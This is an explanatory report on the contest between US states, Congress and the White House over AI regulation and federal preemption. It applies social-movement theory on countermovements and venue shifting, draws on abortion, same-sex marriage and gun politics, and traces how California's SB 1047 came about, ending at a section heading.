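# State legislatures, Congress and the White House as rival venues in the fight over US AI regulation

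## The two sides and the venues open to them

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on artificial intelligence (AI), and state legislatures have filled part of the gap. Since 2024, Colorado, California, New York and other states have passed laws that put duties on companies that build or use AI systems. Opponents have tried to override such laws through Congress, the White House, federal agencies and the courts. When federal law displaces state law, lawyers call it preemption. Since 2025, much of the argument over US AI regulation has been about who may regulate at all. The fight also interests scholars of social movements, who study what happens when one movement's gains provoke a countermovement, an organized effort to stop or reverse them.

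### Two camps inside two larger coalitions

Safety advocates are the groups, researchers and legislators who seek binding rules against severe harms from advanced AI. Their main targets are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Laws usually define these companies by their revenue and the computing power they use in training. California and New York now require them to write protocols against catastrophes. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) lists a biological weapons attack, a power outage and a large-scale hack as examples. The camp includes nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, and the state legislators behind the best-known bills, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York.

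Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good in itself, or urgent, and that rules like these obstruct it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. In Washington the more common argument is about competition with China. White House AI czar David Sacks wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted by AP, that 50 different state regimes "threaten to stifle innovation and jeopardize America's lead in the AI race".

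Most people who want preemption need not believe any of that. The preemption coalition includes everyone working to have federal authority override state AI laws: technology firms, investors, trade groups and White House officials. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting rules are costly to comply with. His example is state laws that require websites to verify a user's age while restricting the personal data needed to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company could make that complaint about any product. CCIA does argue from speed elsewhere. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes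 the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) pointed out that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

The other side is even more varied. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, opposed President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and so did Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, according to Government Technology. Musicians and other performers want to keep laws like Tennessee's, which since 2024 has protected their voices from AI imitation. A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to write a federal framework while leaving state authority intact, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His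 AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

These allies want different things. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who signed the June letter, told the panel that Keith covered that states should keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That would give Washington the subject safety advocates care about most, which is also the subject of Fiefia's own bill. He defends that bill on the ground that Congress has not acted. Some safety advocates, meanwhile, may accept preemption if the federal rules that come with it are strong enough. When two House members proposed the three-year freeze, a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", in the words of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A stronger federal bill could in principle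 meet that objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks states should govern themselves.

The AI industry is split over regulation. Anthropic, a frontier developer, and its co-founder Dario Amodei help fund Public First, a political group that backs candidates who favor stricter rules. Andreessen and other investors fund its rival, Leading the Future.

### Six venues

A venue is an institution with authority to decide a policy question. Venue shifting means moving a conflict, or one's main effort in it, from one venue to another. This can help a side because venues differ in who can start a proceeding, how long a decision takes, whom it binds and how hard it is to reverse.

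State legislatures are the easiest venue to start in. Any state legislator can introduce a bill, and CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most legislatures sit for only part of the year, so bills tend to pass or fail within months, and the governor can veto those that pass. A state law binds conduct only in that state, but its practical effect can be wider because a company with one national product may find it simpler to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A legislature can also undo its own work, as Colorado's did in May 2026 when it replaced the state's 2024 AI Act before the act had taken effect. States can also resist the federal government by means other than legislation. Gardner's *The Theory and Practice of Contestatory Federalism* compared nine federal or quasi-federal countries and found that regional governments used methods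 ranging from lobbying and public campaigns to half-hearted enforcement of national law.

Congress can bind every state at once, but it is slow. Any member can introduce a bill, but party leaders and committee chairs largely control which bills reach a vote. Most bills then need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, both chambers must pass the same text, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats after that month's elections. A bill with only Democratic votes would therefore fall four votes short of ending debate in the Senate, and Trump could veto it even if it passed.

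One way around these hurdles is to attach a provision to a bill that Congress is expected to pass, such as a budget or defense bill. Members often add unrelated provisions to these "must-pass" bills, and certain budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Supporters of preemption tried this with a budget bill and a defense bill in 2025 and failed both times, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Wins last longest in Congress because a statute stays in force until Congress repeals it through the same steps or a court strikes it down.

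A president can sign an executive order, which directs federal officials and agencies, without anyone's vote. The White House floated a version of its order against state AI laws in November 2025, and Trump signed the final text on December 11. The next president can cancel an order by signing another, as Trump had done with President Biden's AI order. Courts can also review whether an order is a constitutional use of authority, as Sehgal (2026) told Vermont legislators.

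Federal agencies make rules, issue guidance and decide on grants within the powers Congress has given them. Outsiders can petition, but agency heads choose what to take up, sometimes at the president's direction. In the December order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national AI transparency standard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set out which state laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. A binding rule usually requires public notice, a comment period and reasons that a court can examine, so it normally takes a year or more. A policy statement lacks the force of law but is quicker to issue, though the FTC did not ask for comments on a proposed one until July 2026. New commissioners can reverse either, but they must repeat the procedure to reverse a rule.

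Courts can rule only when someone sues, and the plaintiff has to show an injury. The plaintiff can be a company that a state law regulates, a state, or the federal government. Attorney General Pam Bondi set up a task force in January 2026 to sue states over their AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* (2026). First rulings can come quickly, but appeals can take years. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota on July 27, 2026 over a ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an emergency order on July 31 and a longer-lasting one on September 4, largely because xAI had waited three months to sue. The company appealed. A trial judge's ruling mainly binds the parties, while a Supreme Court ruling binds the whole country, and Congress cannot reverse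 it by statute if it rests on the Constitution.

Opponents of the AI companies can sue too. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and later asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*.

Elections are held on a fixed schedule and decide who sits in most of the other venues. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and 41 of its 48 won, with two races still uncalled. The gap in win rates is weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Electing a candidate doesn't settle any AI rule, and winners can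 disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out for state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Voters can undo the result at the next election. Local ballot measures, unlike candidate races, decide policy directly, and 43 cities voted in November to restrict data center development.

### How federal law displaces state law

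The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges in every state must follow it even when state law conflicts with it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes two main ways a federal statute can override a state one.

In express preemption, Congress writes the override of state law into the statute. Disputes are then about what the wording means. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. A court would have to decide what counts as new and as substantive. Congress often adds a savings clause, which names kinds of state law that survive. The FRONTIER Act has several, including one for the protection of minors.

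In implied preemption, a court infers from a federal statute's structure and purpose that it overrides state law. Field preemption applies when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest is so dominant, that states have no room to regulate, as with nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's purpose. A statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car safety regulation displaced injury claims under state law that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover. A federal AI law could therefore displace more state law than its preemption clause lists. Courts also presume that statutes do not override the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins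 and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

A federal standard can leave states more or less room to regulate, depending on whether Congress makes it a ceiling or a floor. Suppose a federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. Under ceiling preemption, no state could require a report within three days. Under floor preemption, a state could require a report within three days but could not allow 30. A moratorium goes further than a ceiling because it bans states from enacting or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and Congress can impose one without setting a federal standard to replace them.

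A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, because an executive order is not a statute. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, notes that Trump's December order does not claim to preempt any state law. Agency rules can preempt state law, but only under power that Congress has delegated. Without that power, the Supreme Court has said, an agency "literally has no power to act" (quoted in Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption*, 2017). An executive order needs a similar basis, either in a statute or in the president's own constitutional powers. The Justice Department can still sue, but Bullock doubted that it would find many state laws that conflict with federal AI regulation, because there is so little of it.

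Congress can also offer states money with conditions attached instead of ordering them to act, as it did when it withheld highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the money, and the threatened loss must not amount to coercion. An agency handing out the money can add only conditions that Congress has authorized.

Lawyers have raised both points against the December order's treatment of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created the fund, worth about $42.5 billion, to extend broadband through the states. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny states with "onerous" AI laws their share of the money not meant for building networks, which Bullock puts at more than $21 billion in total. TechInformed reported doubts that the department can withhold the money without clearer direction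 from Congress, and the law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) expected states to claim coercion. Bullock still thought the funding threat was the part of the order most likely to change what states do, because small rural states need the money, while California and New York can manage without it.

### Main moves, 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
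- May 17, 2024: Governor Jared Polis signs Colorado's AI Act.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier AI safety bill.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, California's frontier AI transparency law.
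- December 2025: Congress leaves preemption out of the annual defense bill.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety.
- January 9, 2026: Bondi establishes the AI Litigation Task Force.
- February 12, 2026: The White House writes to Utah's Senate majority leader against Fiefia's bill, HB 286.
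- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws and publishes a legislative framework.
- May 14, 2026: Polis signs a narrower replacement for Colorado's AI Act.
- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose a draft bill with three-year preemption.
- June 2026: Bores loses a Democratic congressional primary in New York.
- July 1, 2026: The FTC votes to seek comment on a policy statement about preemption of state AI laws.
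- July 23, 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- September 2026: Twenty-six attorneys general ask Congress not to preempt state AI laws.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.
- November 19, 2026: Trahan releases an outline that changes the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption.

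## What scholars predict when opposing movements compete across venues

The fight over state AI laws moved between state capitols, Congress and the White House within about two years. Scholars of social movements have described similar shifts between venues in older American conflicts, especially those over abortion, same-sex marriage and guns. Much of what they claim could apply to AI, but some of their claims are so loose that almost any sequence of events would fit. A fair test therefore has to start with what each claim rules out.

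### How one movement provokes another

Sociologists used to study a movement mainly through its dealings with the authorities. Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, objected that this left out the organized opponents who often decide how a movement fares. He suggested thinking of the two sides as nations at war. Each has a pool of resources and a choice of battlefields, and can be strong in the streets but weak in court. A victory or defeat in one venue changes where the next big battle happens.

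Zald used abortion as his example. After supporters of legal abortion won in the Supreme Court, opponents turned to blocking federal funding for abortions. He assumed they still wanted to win over the Court, but they had nothing left to fight about there until they found new constitutional grounds or a persuasive new argument from biology.

Zald acknowledged that the comparison with war fails in some respects. Movements are loose collections of groups, many of which only try to persuade, and a government can arbitrate between movements, whereas nobody can do so between great powers. Governments can also take sides, and not always the same side at every level. At the height of the civil rights movement, national authorities could favor the movement while local elites in the South backed the white citizens' councils that opposed it. In Zald's account, a winning movement either captures officials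 or changes the premises of their decisions. Its opponents then have less official power to draw on and must look for other targets.

Zald used James Coleman's 1957 work on conflict in local communities to explain why one side's activity stirs up the other. An active movement raises the risk that its opponents will lose something they value unless they act, and it gives them something specific to act against. People who dislike a change but see no way to affect it often do nothing until there is a bill or lawsuit they can oppose. But Zald thought the idea of an endless spiral too simple, because one side's strength sometimes makes the other side's supporters despair and not take part.

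Zald and Bert Useem (1987, quoted in Dorf and Tarrow's 2014 *Strange Bedfellows*) later called the relationship between opposing movements a "loosely coupled tango of mobilization and countermobilization", in which the state can step in to help either side. "Loosely coupled" means that each side's moves influence the other's without dictating them, so a long pause or an odd choice of target doesn't refute the idea.

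The most developed version comes from David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's 1996 article, *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity*. In Dorf and Tarrow's summary, Meyer and Staggenborg gave three conditions under which a countermovement emerges:

- the original movement shows signs of success;
- some part of the population feels threatened by that success;
- influential allies are available to help the opponents organize.

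A movement that wins nothing should therefore provoke little organized opposition, and threatened people without powerful allies should be angry but poorly organized. The conditions are easier to confirm than to refute, because almost any countermovement will turn out to have had some ally and some grievance. The informative cases are those where a movement succeeded and no countermovement appeared.

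Meyer and Staggenborg's more original claim is that a movement's opponent is part of its political opportunity structure, meaning the features of the political setting that help or hinder it, such as allies in office and open institutions. Earlier scholars had mostly looked for these features in governments and parties. Meyer and Staggenborg argue that each side also keeps changing the conditions the other faces. If an antiabortion group helps elect a friendly governor, for instance, abortion rights groups in that state are less likely to win in the capitol, but they may find it easier to raise money.

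The branches of the US federal government share power with one another and with the states, so a side that loses in one place can continue the fight in another. It can change venue, say from a legislature to a court, or change the scale of the conflict by taking a state dispute to Washington or a national one to the states.

Dorf and Tarrow concede that political opportunity structure is a "capacious" concept, which makes it hard to test. If any favorable circumstance counts as an opportunity, a scholar can find one behind every choice a movement made. Scholars can avoid this by identifying the opportunity before looking at the choice, for example by checking which party controlled a chamber at the time.

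### Abortion politics before and after *Roe*

Meyer and Staggenborg based their theory on the abortion conflict, and *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (Staggenborg 2024) follows that conflict past the Supreme Court's 2022 reversal of Roe v. Wade. The two sides have made most of the moves the theory describes, though not always in a neat order.

Before 1973, supporters of legal abortion lobbied, sued, demonstrated and ran referral services for women who needed a doctor. The National Association for Repeal of Abortion Laws (NARAL) could switch venues when it saw an opening because it worked with women's liberation, religious and medical groups, according to research by Drew Halfmann that Staggenborg cites. A group's ability to switch venues thus depends partly on whom it already works with. Opponents were also organizing before the Supreme Court ruled.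 Several states had reformed their abortion laws, the first freestanding abortion clinic had opened in New York in 1970, and opponents could build on the infrastructure of the Catholic Church, so all three of Meyer and Staggenborg's conditions were in place. Zald would add that opposition to abortion had long been part of established institutions, and that the abortion-rights movement's successes turned it into a campaign.

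In January 1973 the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade*. Opponents immediately asked Congress for a constitutional amendment banning abortion, because an ordinary statute could not undo a constitutional ruling. When that failed, they worked through state legislatures, in the courts and in the streets, where some blocked access to clinics and a few murdered doctors and clinic staff. They also kept trying in Congress, and in the late 1970s the Hyde Amendment cut off federal funding for abortions, a turn that Zald noticed at the time.

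Abortion rights groups followed, with NARAL's state affiliates and the National Organization for Women fighting restrictions in state capitols and local activists escorting patients into clinics. Staggenborg thinks that it was harder to mobilize people after a decisive win, and that the movement survived largely because its opponents kept giving it something to respond to. When the antiabortion campaign Operation Rescue blockaded clinics in the late 1980s, many local people came out to defend them.

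Both sides also kept returning to the Supreme Court. The justices struck down most state and local restrictions in 1983, but in *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services* (1989) they allowed important ones, which seemed to invite further challenges to *Roe*. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Court declined to overturn *Roe* but permitted restrictions, such as a 24-hour waiting period, that did not place an "undue burden" on women.

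Each side announced that it had lost. Staggenborg sees this as a tactic, because leaders knew that a threat brings in supporters. She may be right, but both sides had also lost something. Abortion opponents had hoped to see *Roe* overturned, and abortion rights groups now faced new fights over restrictions in every state. The episode shows that a movement can present a mixed result as a defeat without necessarily being insincere.

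The two movements' roles changed when the Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. After almost 50 years united by one goal, antiabortion activists disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted state bans, others wanted to stop interstate travel or abortion pills, and a few wanted a broader social safety net. Abortion rights supporters turned to ballot measures. Voters in Kansas, a traditionally Republican state, refused to remove abortion protections from their constitution, and Ohio voters added such protections to theirs in 2023. Many other states still passed bans. Staggenborg also doubts that the abortion rights side can stay mobilized for as long as its opponents did. She points out that movements need some victories to keep going, so threat alone may not sustain one for decades.

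Scholars built the theory partly from the US abortion conflict, so that conflict can illustrate the theory but cannot independently confirm it. Meyer and Staggenborg (2008), in *Opposing movement strategies in U.S. abortion politics*, returned to the conflict using historical accounts and data on events reported in the New York Times from 1959 to 1996. They found that a movement's strategies depended on both political opportunities and its opponent's actions. They also noted that the two sides respond to the same opportunities. This makes it hard to establish what caused a movement to act. If both sides turn to a state legislature after an election changes its majority, one may seem to have followed the other when each was reacting to the election.

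Another explanation for lasting conflict depends less on how movements respond to each other. The Society Pages, a sociology website, compared the United States with Britain and Canada. All three countries had large antiabortion movements that tried to get their issue onto a major party's agenda, but only the American one succeeded. British and Canadian party leaders preferred to talk about the economy and had the power to keep abortion fights off the agenda, while American party leaders have much less of that power. The website lists a powerful Supreme Court, strong private medical professionals and a decentralized system "where controversies can live on" as further reasons why the American conflict lasted. On this account, party leaders' limited control of the agenda matters as well as the number of open venues.

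### When the opponents move first

In most of this research, a movement acts and its opponents react. Dorf, a law professor, and Tarrow, a political scientist, argued that the order was reversed for same-sex marriage, with opponents organizing against the goal before the movement had seriously taken it up. They call this anticipatory countermobilization.

Three same-sex couples sued Hawaii in 1991 for the right to marry, and by 1993 the case, *Baehr v. Lewin*, had shown that a court might take their claim seriously. The large lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) organizations had not planned the suit. They had given marriage low priority, partly because they feared overreaching. Social conservatives worried that the Constitution would require every other state to recognize same-sex marriages performed in Hawaii. In 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act (DOMA), which defined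 marriage for federal purposes as the union of a man and a woman. Fifteen states passed similar laws in 1995 and 1996. No state allowed same-sex couples to marry until after a Massachusetts court ruling in 2003.

Dorf and Tarrow interviewed ten of the movement's leaders in 2012 to find out whether these bans had pushed it toward marriage. All ten had legal training and had been active since at least the early 1990s. The interviewers asked each leader whether the movement had come to focus more on marriage, and why. They brought up their own explanation only after the leader had offered one.

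Three leaders named the opponents' campaign as a very important factor without prompting, and five more agreed when the interviewers suggested it. The other two did not think it was a major factor, although one of them conceded that ballot initiatives against gay rights had pushed the movement toward marriage.

Eight of the ten leaders supported this explanation, three of them unprompted. Those three answers are stronger evidence than the five prompted ones, because people tend to agree with a plausible idea an interviewer suggests. The leaders were also recalling events up to two decades old, and lawyers may be inclined to see their history as a series of legal attacks and responses. Half of the leaders pointed to the court cases in Hawaii and Vermont as catalysts, which suggests that lawyers instead took up the marriage issue because they began to think they could win.

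Dorf and Tarrow do not claim to have settled the question, but they argue that the leaders had little reason to invent a story that makes them look as if they let their opponents set the agenda. They also found that the leaders had been under pressure from same-sex couples, who had been asking the organizations for help with marrying since before anyone thought it realistic. Some couples became angry when the lawyers turned them away. Dorf and Tarrow therefore describe a triangle of opponents, organizations and ordinary couples, in which the bans angered the couples, who then pressed the organizations.

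Other research they cite supports parts of this. Amy Stone counted 146 antigay measures that the religious right placed on ballots between 1974 and 2009. LGBT groups lost many of these votes at first. They had to divert money and staff to election campaigns, and they gradually learned to run professional ones. Verta Taylor and her colleagues studied people who took part in same-sex weddings in San Francisco that later lost their legal validity. Nearly half said they had afterwards shifted their activism from other causes to marriage.

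The early bans on same-sex marriage were easy to pass because they protected existing law, and defending the status quo is usually easier than changing it. Dorf and Tarrow think such victories are often temporary. In 2012, voters in three states approved same-sex marriage, the first time it had won a popular vote in the country, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down DOMA's definition of marriage. But it would be too much to credit the bans with these changes, because attitudes were shifting among Americans of all ages at the same time.

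An attack in advance can also make a movement retreat. When opponents of the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination, warned that it would lead to women being drafted, some women's rights activists distanced themselves from the idea of drafting women. After the Second World War, American labor leaders often renounced radical aims under pressure from anticommunists. Dorf and Tarrow don't settle when movements defy such attacks and when they retreat, though they guess that defiance is most likely on polarizing social issues. Their marriage case suggests that defiance also depends on existing demand. Many couples already wanted the marriages that the new laws forbade, and a ban on something few people want might provoke nobody.

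### Opponents with unequal resources

Laschever and Meyer (2021), in *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, tested whether opposing movements are similar in size by studying 26 gun control groups and 29 gun rights groups between 1945 and 2015. They used news accounts, government records, opinion polls and data on the groups' capacity. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew public attention to guns. But gun rights groups had more stable revenue, which made them far less dependent on moments of public attention, and they kept growing for longer.

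This qualifies the idea that a threat mobilizes the losing side. A well-funded movement can keep its staff and lobbyists through quiet years and even after it wins, while a poorer one has to wait for the next shock. But Laschever and Meyer measured the growth of organizations, and a group can grow for years without changing any laws.

Money and expertise also affect where two sides compete. Zald compared the opponents and supporters of nuclear power in the 1970s. The opponents looked like a mass movement and could march on Washington. The supporters looked more like an established pressure group, with one or two main associations and far more technical expertise. Zald found it hard to imagine them marching, but he still treated them as one side of a movement conflict. By that standard, a coalition of technology firms and trade groups can also act as a countermovement, even if it seldom holds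 street protests.

### Telling a shift from a search

Venue shifting can look much like two other activities, and a test that confuses them will find shifts everywhere.

Venue shopping is the search for the decision setting where a group is most likely to reach its goals. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out the theory in 1993. A group can consider other venues and decide to stay where it is, or it can shift venues without much shopping, for instance when a hostile ruling leaves only one place to go.

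*Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003) examines Canadian forest advocacy, which campaigners took to the international level. It supports the basic theory of venue shopping but adds three complications. First, groups experiment, and their choices are often less calculated than the word "shopping" suggests or other studies had assumed. Second, they choose venues partly to suit their own organizational needs and identities, so a group of litigators may sue where a group of former legislators would draft a bill. Third, groups learn. A group that comes to see a problem as a matter of international trade instead of local land management, for example, may move to a new venue for that reason and not because it has just lost in the old one.

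Pralle's findings make the theory more realistic and harder to refute. A group's choice of a venue where it can win fits the theory, but so can an unpromising choice if one says the group was experimenting or expressing its identity. For a fair test, a choice that made no strategic sense at the time should count against the strategic explanation, even if another explanation exists.

Shifts between venues are also hard to identify because large movements work in several at once. Staggenborg describes years in which both sides of the abortion conflict lobbied, sued, campaigned and demonstrated at the same time. A new lawsuit in such a period doesn't show that either side changed venues. A shift requires a change in where a movement puts its main effort, which researchers can look for in budgets, staff, bills and lawsuits, and in what leaders said they were doing. The order of events also matters,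 because a lost vote can't have caused a lawsuit that the group prepared beforehand.

### Six predictions

The claims above lead to six predictions about opposing movements. Scholars have stated some of them outright, while others are inferences from their findings on particular conflicts.

1. *Defeat in one venue leads to a move to another.* Zald states this directly. Meyer and Staggenborg, as Dorf and Tarrow report them, say only that a loser *can* move, which no evidence could refute. The version worth testing is therefore that most major defeats lead to a shift. It gains support if, within months of a lost vote, a veto or an adverse ruling, the loser puts new effort into a different venue and less into the old one. It loses support if the loser tries again in the same place, gives up, or had begun the new effort before the defeat. Leaving public institutions altogether would count against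 it as well, as when white citizens' councils in the South answered civil rights victories by founding private schools.

2. *The opponent follows into the new venue.* Scholars have observed this in particular conflicts. Abortion rights groups went to the state capitols after their opponents did, and LGBT groups learned to fight ballot campaigns that they had not chosen. The general rule is an inference from such cases. Good evidence would be an opponent that had little presence in a venue and built one after the other side arrived. Groups that keep permanent offices in Washington cannot be said to follow anyone into Congress. The prediction fails if the opponent ignores the new venue or answers by opening a fight somewhere else, and it gets no support if both sides arrived together after the same election.

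3. *Each side picks venues where its allies hold power.* The theory of venue shopping holds that groups look for the best prospects, and treating friendly officials as the main part of those prospects is a simplification inferred from it. Meyer and Staggenborg list allies as a condition for a countermovement to form, which is a different matter. The prediction holds up if groups go to sympathetic chambers, governors or agencies and leave when control changes hands. Heavy spending in a hostile venue while a friendlier one stands open counts against it. One has to identify the allies beforehand, by party or past votes, because otherwise anyone who later helped will look like an ally all along. First moves are the best test. A side that merely follows its opponent will often end up where the opponent has friends.

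4. *The threatened side mobilizes more than the winner.* Staggenborg says this about both *Roe* and *Dobbs*. After a clear win, the loser's donations, membership and new organizations should grow faster than the winner's. If the winner grows just as fast, or the loser shrinks, the prediction fails, and Zald's remark about despair gives a reason why it might. Because one side may simply be richer, as in the conflict over guns, the right comparison is between each side and its own earlier level. Total spending says little about who felt threatened.

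5. *No win is final while other venues stay open.* The Society Pages comes close to stating this when it explains why American controversies last, and Dorf and Tarrow say that federalism and the separation of powers let both sides maintain their struggle. As a general rule it is an inference. It also needs a time limit, since somebody will challenge almost any political decision eventually. A reasonable standard is a serious challenge in another venue within a year or two. A loser that stops fighting although it could still bring a bill or a lawsuit would be evidence against it. A challenge need not succeed to count: *Roe* stood for 49 years while its opponents attacked it, so a win that isn't final can still last a long time.

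6. *A preemptive ban can provoke the mobilization it was meant to prevent.* Dorf and Tarrow state this for same-sex marriage and ask whether it holds elsewhere. "Preemptive" here means "in advance" and has nothing to do with federal law overriding state law, though a federal ban on future state laws could be both. The evidence to look for is people or groups who had played no part in the issue, who joined after someone proposed the ban, and who gave it as their reason. A movement that was already growing at the same rate would count against the prediction, and so would one that lowered its aims in response. If the movement was already winning the laws that the ban targets, the ban is an ordinary reaction to its success, and only its effect on newcomers bears on Dorf and Tarrow's idea. And because the claim is that a ban *can* provoke mobilization, a single clear case would confirm it without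 showing how often it happens.

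## How safety advocates won laws in state legislatures

Safety advocates took their campaign to the states before they had lost anything in Washington. In September 2023, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of a California law on advanced AI. President Biden signed his executive order on AI safety the following month. When Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, federal AI policy was still favorable to the advocates. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California and New York passed narrower laws on the same subject in 2025, and Illinois and Connecticut passed AI laws in 2026.

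### What the states offered

Congress had passed no general AI law, but state legislators were already writing their own. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. It also examines 18 reports by state committees set up to study AI. The committees paid more attention to AI's benefits than to its risks, which they often treated superficially, so advocates worried about catastrophes could not count on support in every state.

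California was more promising because its governor was a Democrat and, as TIME noted when Wiener published his outline, Democrats held a supermajority in both chambers. New York, Illinois and Connecticut also had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their laws. Single-party control removes some of the standoffs that stop bills in Congress, though Newsom's veto shows that it doesn't guarantee a signature.

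A California law also reaches most of the leading AI companies. Newsom counted 32 of the world's top 50 in his state, and Wiener told TIME that California's rules would have "a global impact". New York has fewer AI companies, but its law applies to models that companies deploy there, wherever they are based. Few frontier developers would give up their New York customers to avoid a reporting duty.

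Wiener had already written a state law to replace dropped federal rules. His 2018 California net neutrality law barred internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. He told Albergotti (2024), in *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, that the federal government had failed on net neutrality and data privacy and that California had stepped in. He did not put AI in quite the same category, because he gave Biden credit for trying.

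### Whether Washington's inaction sent them there

Wiener blamed Congress more as time went on. The day before he published his outline, he told TIME that he would ideally want a strong federal scheme and that he supported the efforts in Congress and the White House. But he said California had a history of acting when the federal government moved too slowly or not at all. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, noted without complaint that Congress was weighing two AI proposals. To justify his own proposal, Wiener stressed there that lawmakers had let social media spread before they looked at its risks.

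Five months later, Senator Scott Wiener's office took a different tone in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, calling Congress "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order "in doubt". The order was still intact, but a presidential election was nine months away. On the day of the announcement, the Commerce Department launched a consortium to support its new AI Safety Institute, and Wiener's office said that SB 1047 would carry the consortium's work forward in California. The office thus presented the bill as both a substitute for action by Congress and a complement to the Biden administration's work.

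Two weeks later, Wiener told Albergotti that an executive order "has its limits" and that safety standards would not be reliably binding until Congress put them into a statute, which he did not expect it to do. In KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, he said he would love a single federal law, but that Congress had not come close to passing one.

A state senator can't introduce a bill in Congress, however, so Wiener's choice of venue says little about strategy. The groups behind the bill had more freedom to choose. In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means that it helps to write the text and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors:

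- the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk;
- Encode Justice, a youth organization;
- Economic Security California, an advocacy group concerned with economic power.

In a statement for the bill's launch, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that California had an "essential role" in making companies adopt the industry's best practices. In their launch statements, Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice talked about protecting her generation, and Teri Olle of Economic Security California talked about the handful of companies that dominate the market. None of the three complained about Congress in these statements. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, supported the bill and said it made sense to start in California because the technology had taken off there.

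These are press statements, and complaining about Congress helps state legislators answer critics who say they are intruding on federal authority. But the statements are consistent with the dates. The advocates would have preferred a federal law but did not expect to get one, and California had a legislator willing to author a bill and a friendly majority. None of the advocates pointed to a federal bill they had fought for and lost. The opportunity in California explains their choice better than the obstacles in Congress do.

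Wiener was right to doubt that Biden's order would last. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office.

### What SB 1047 asked of developers

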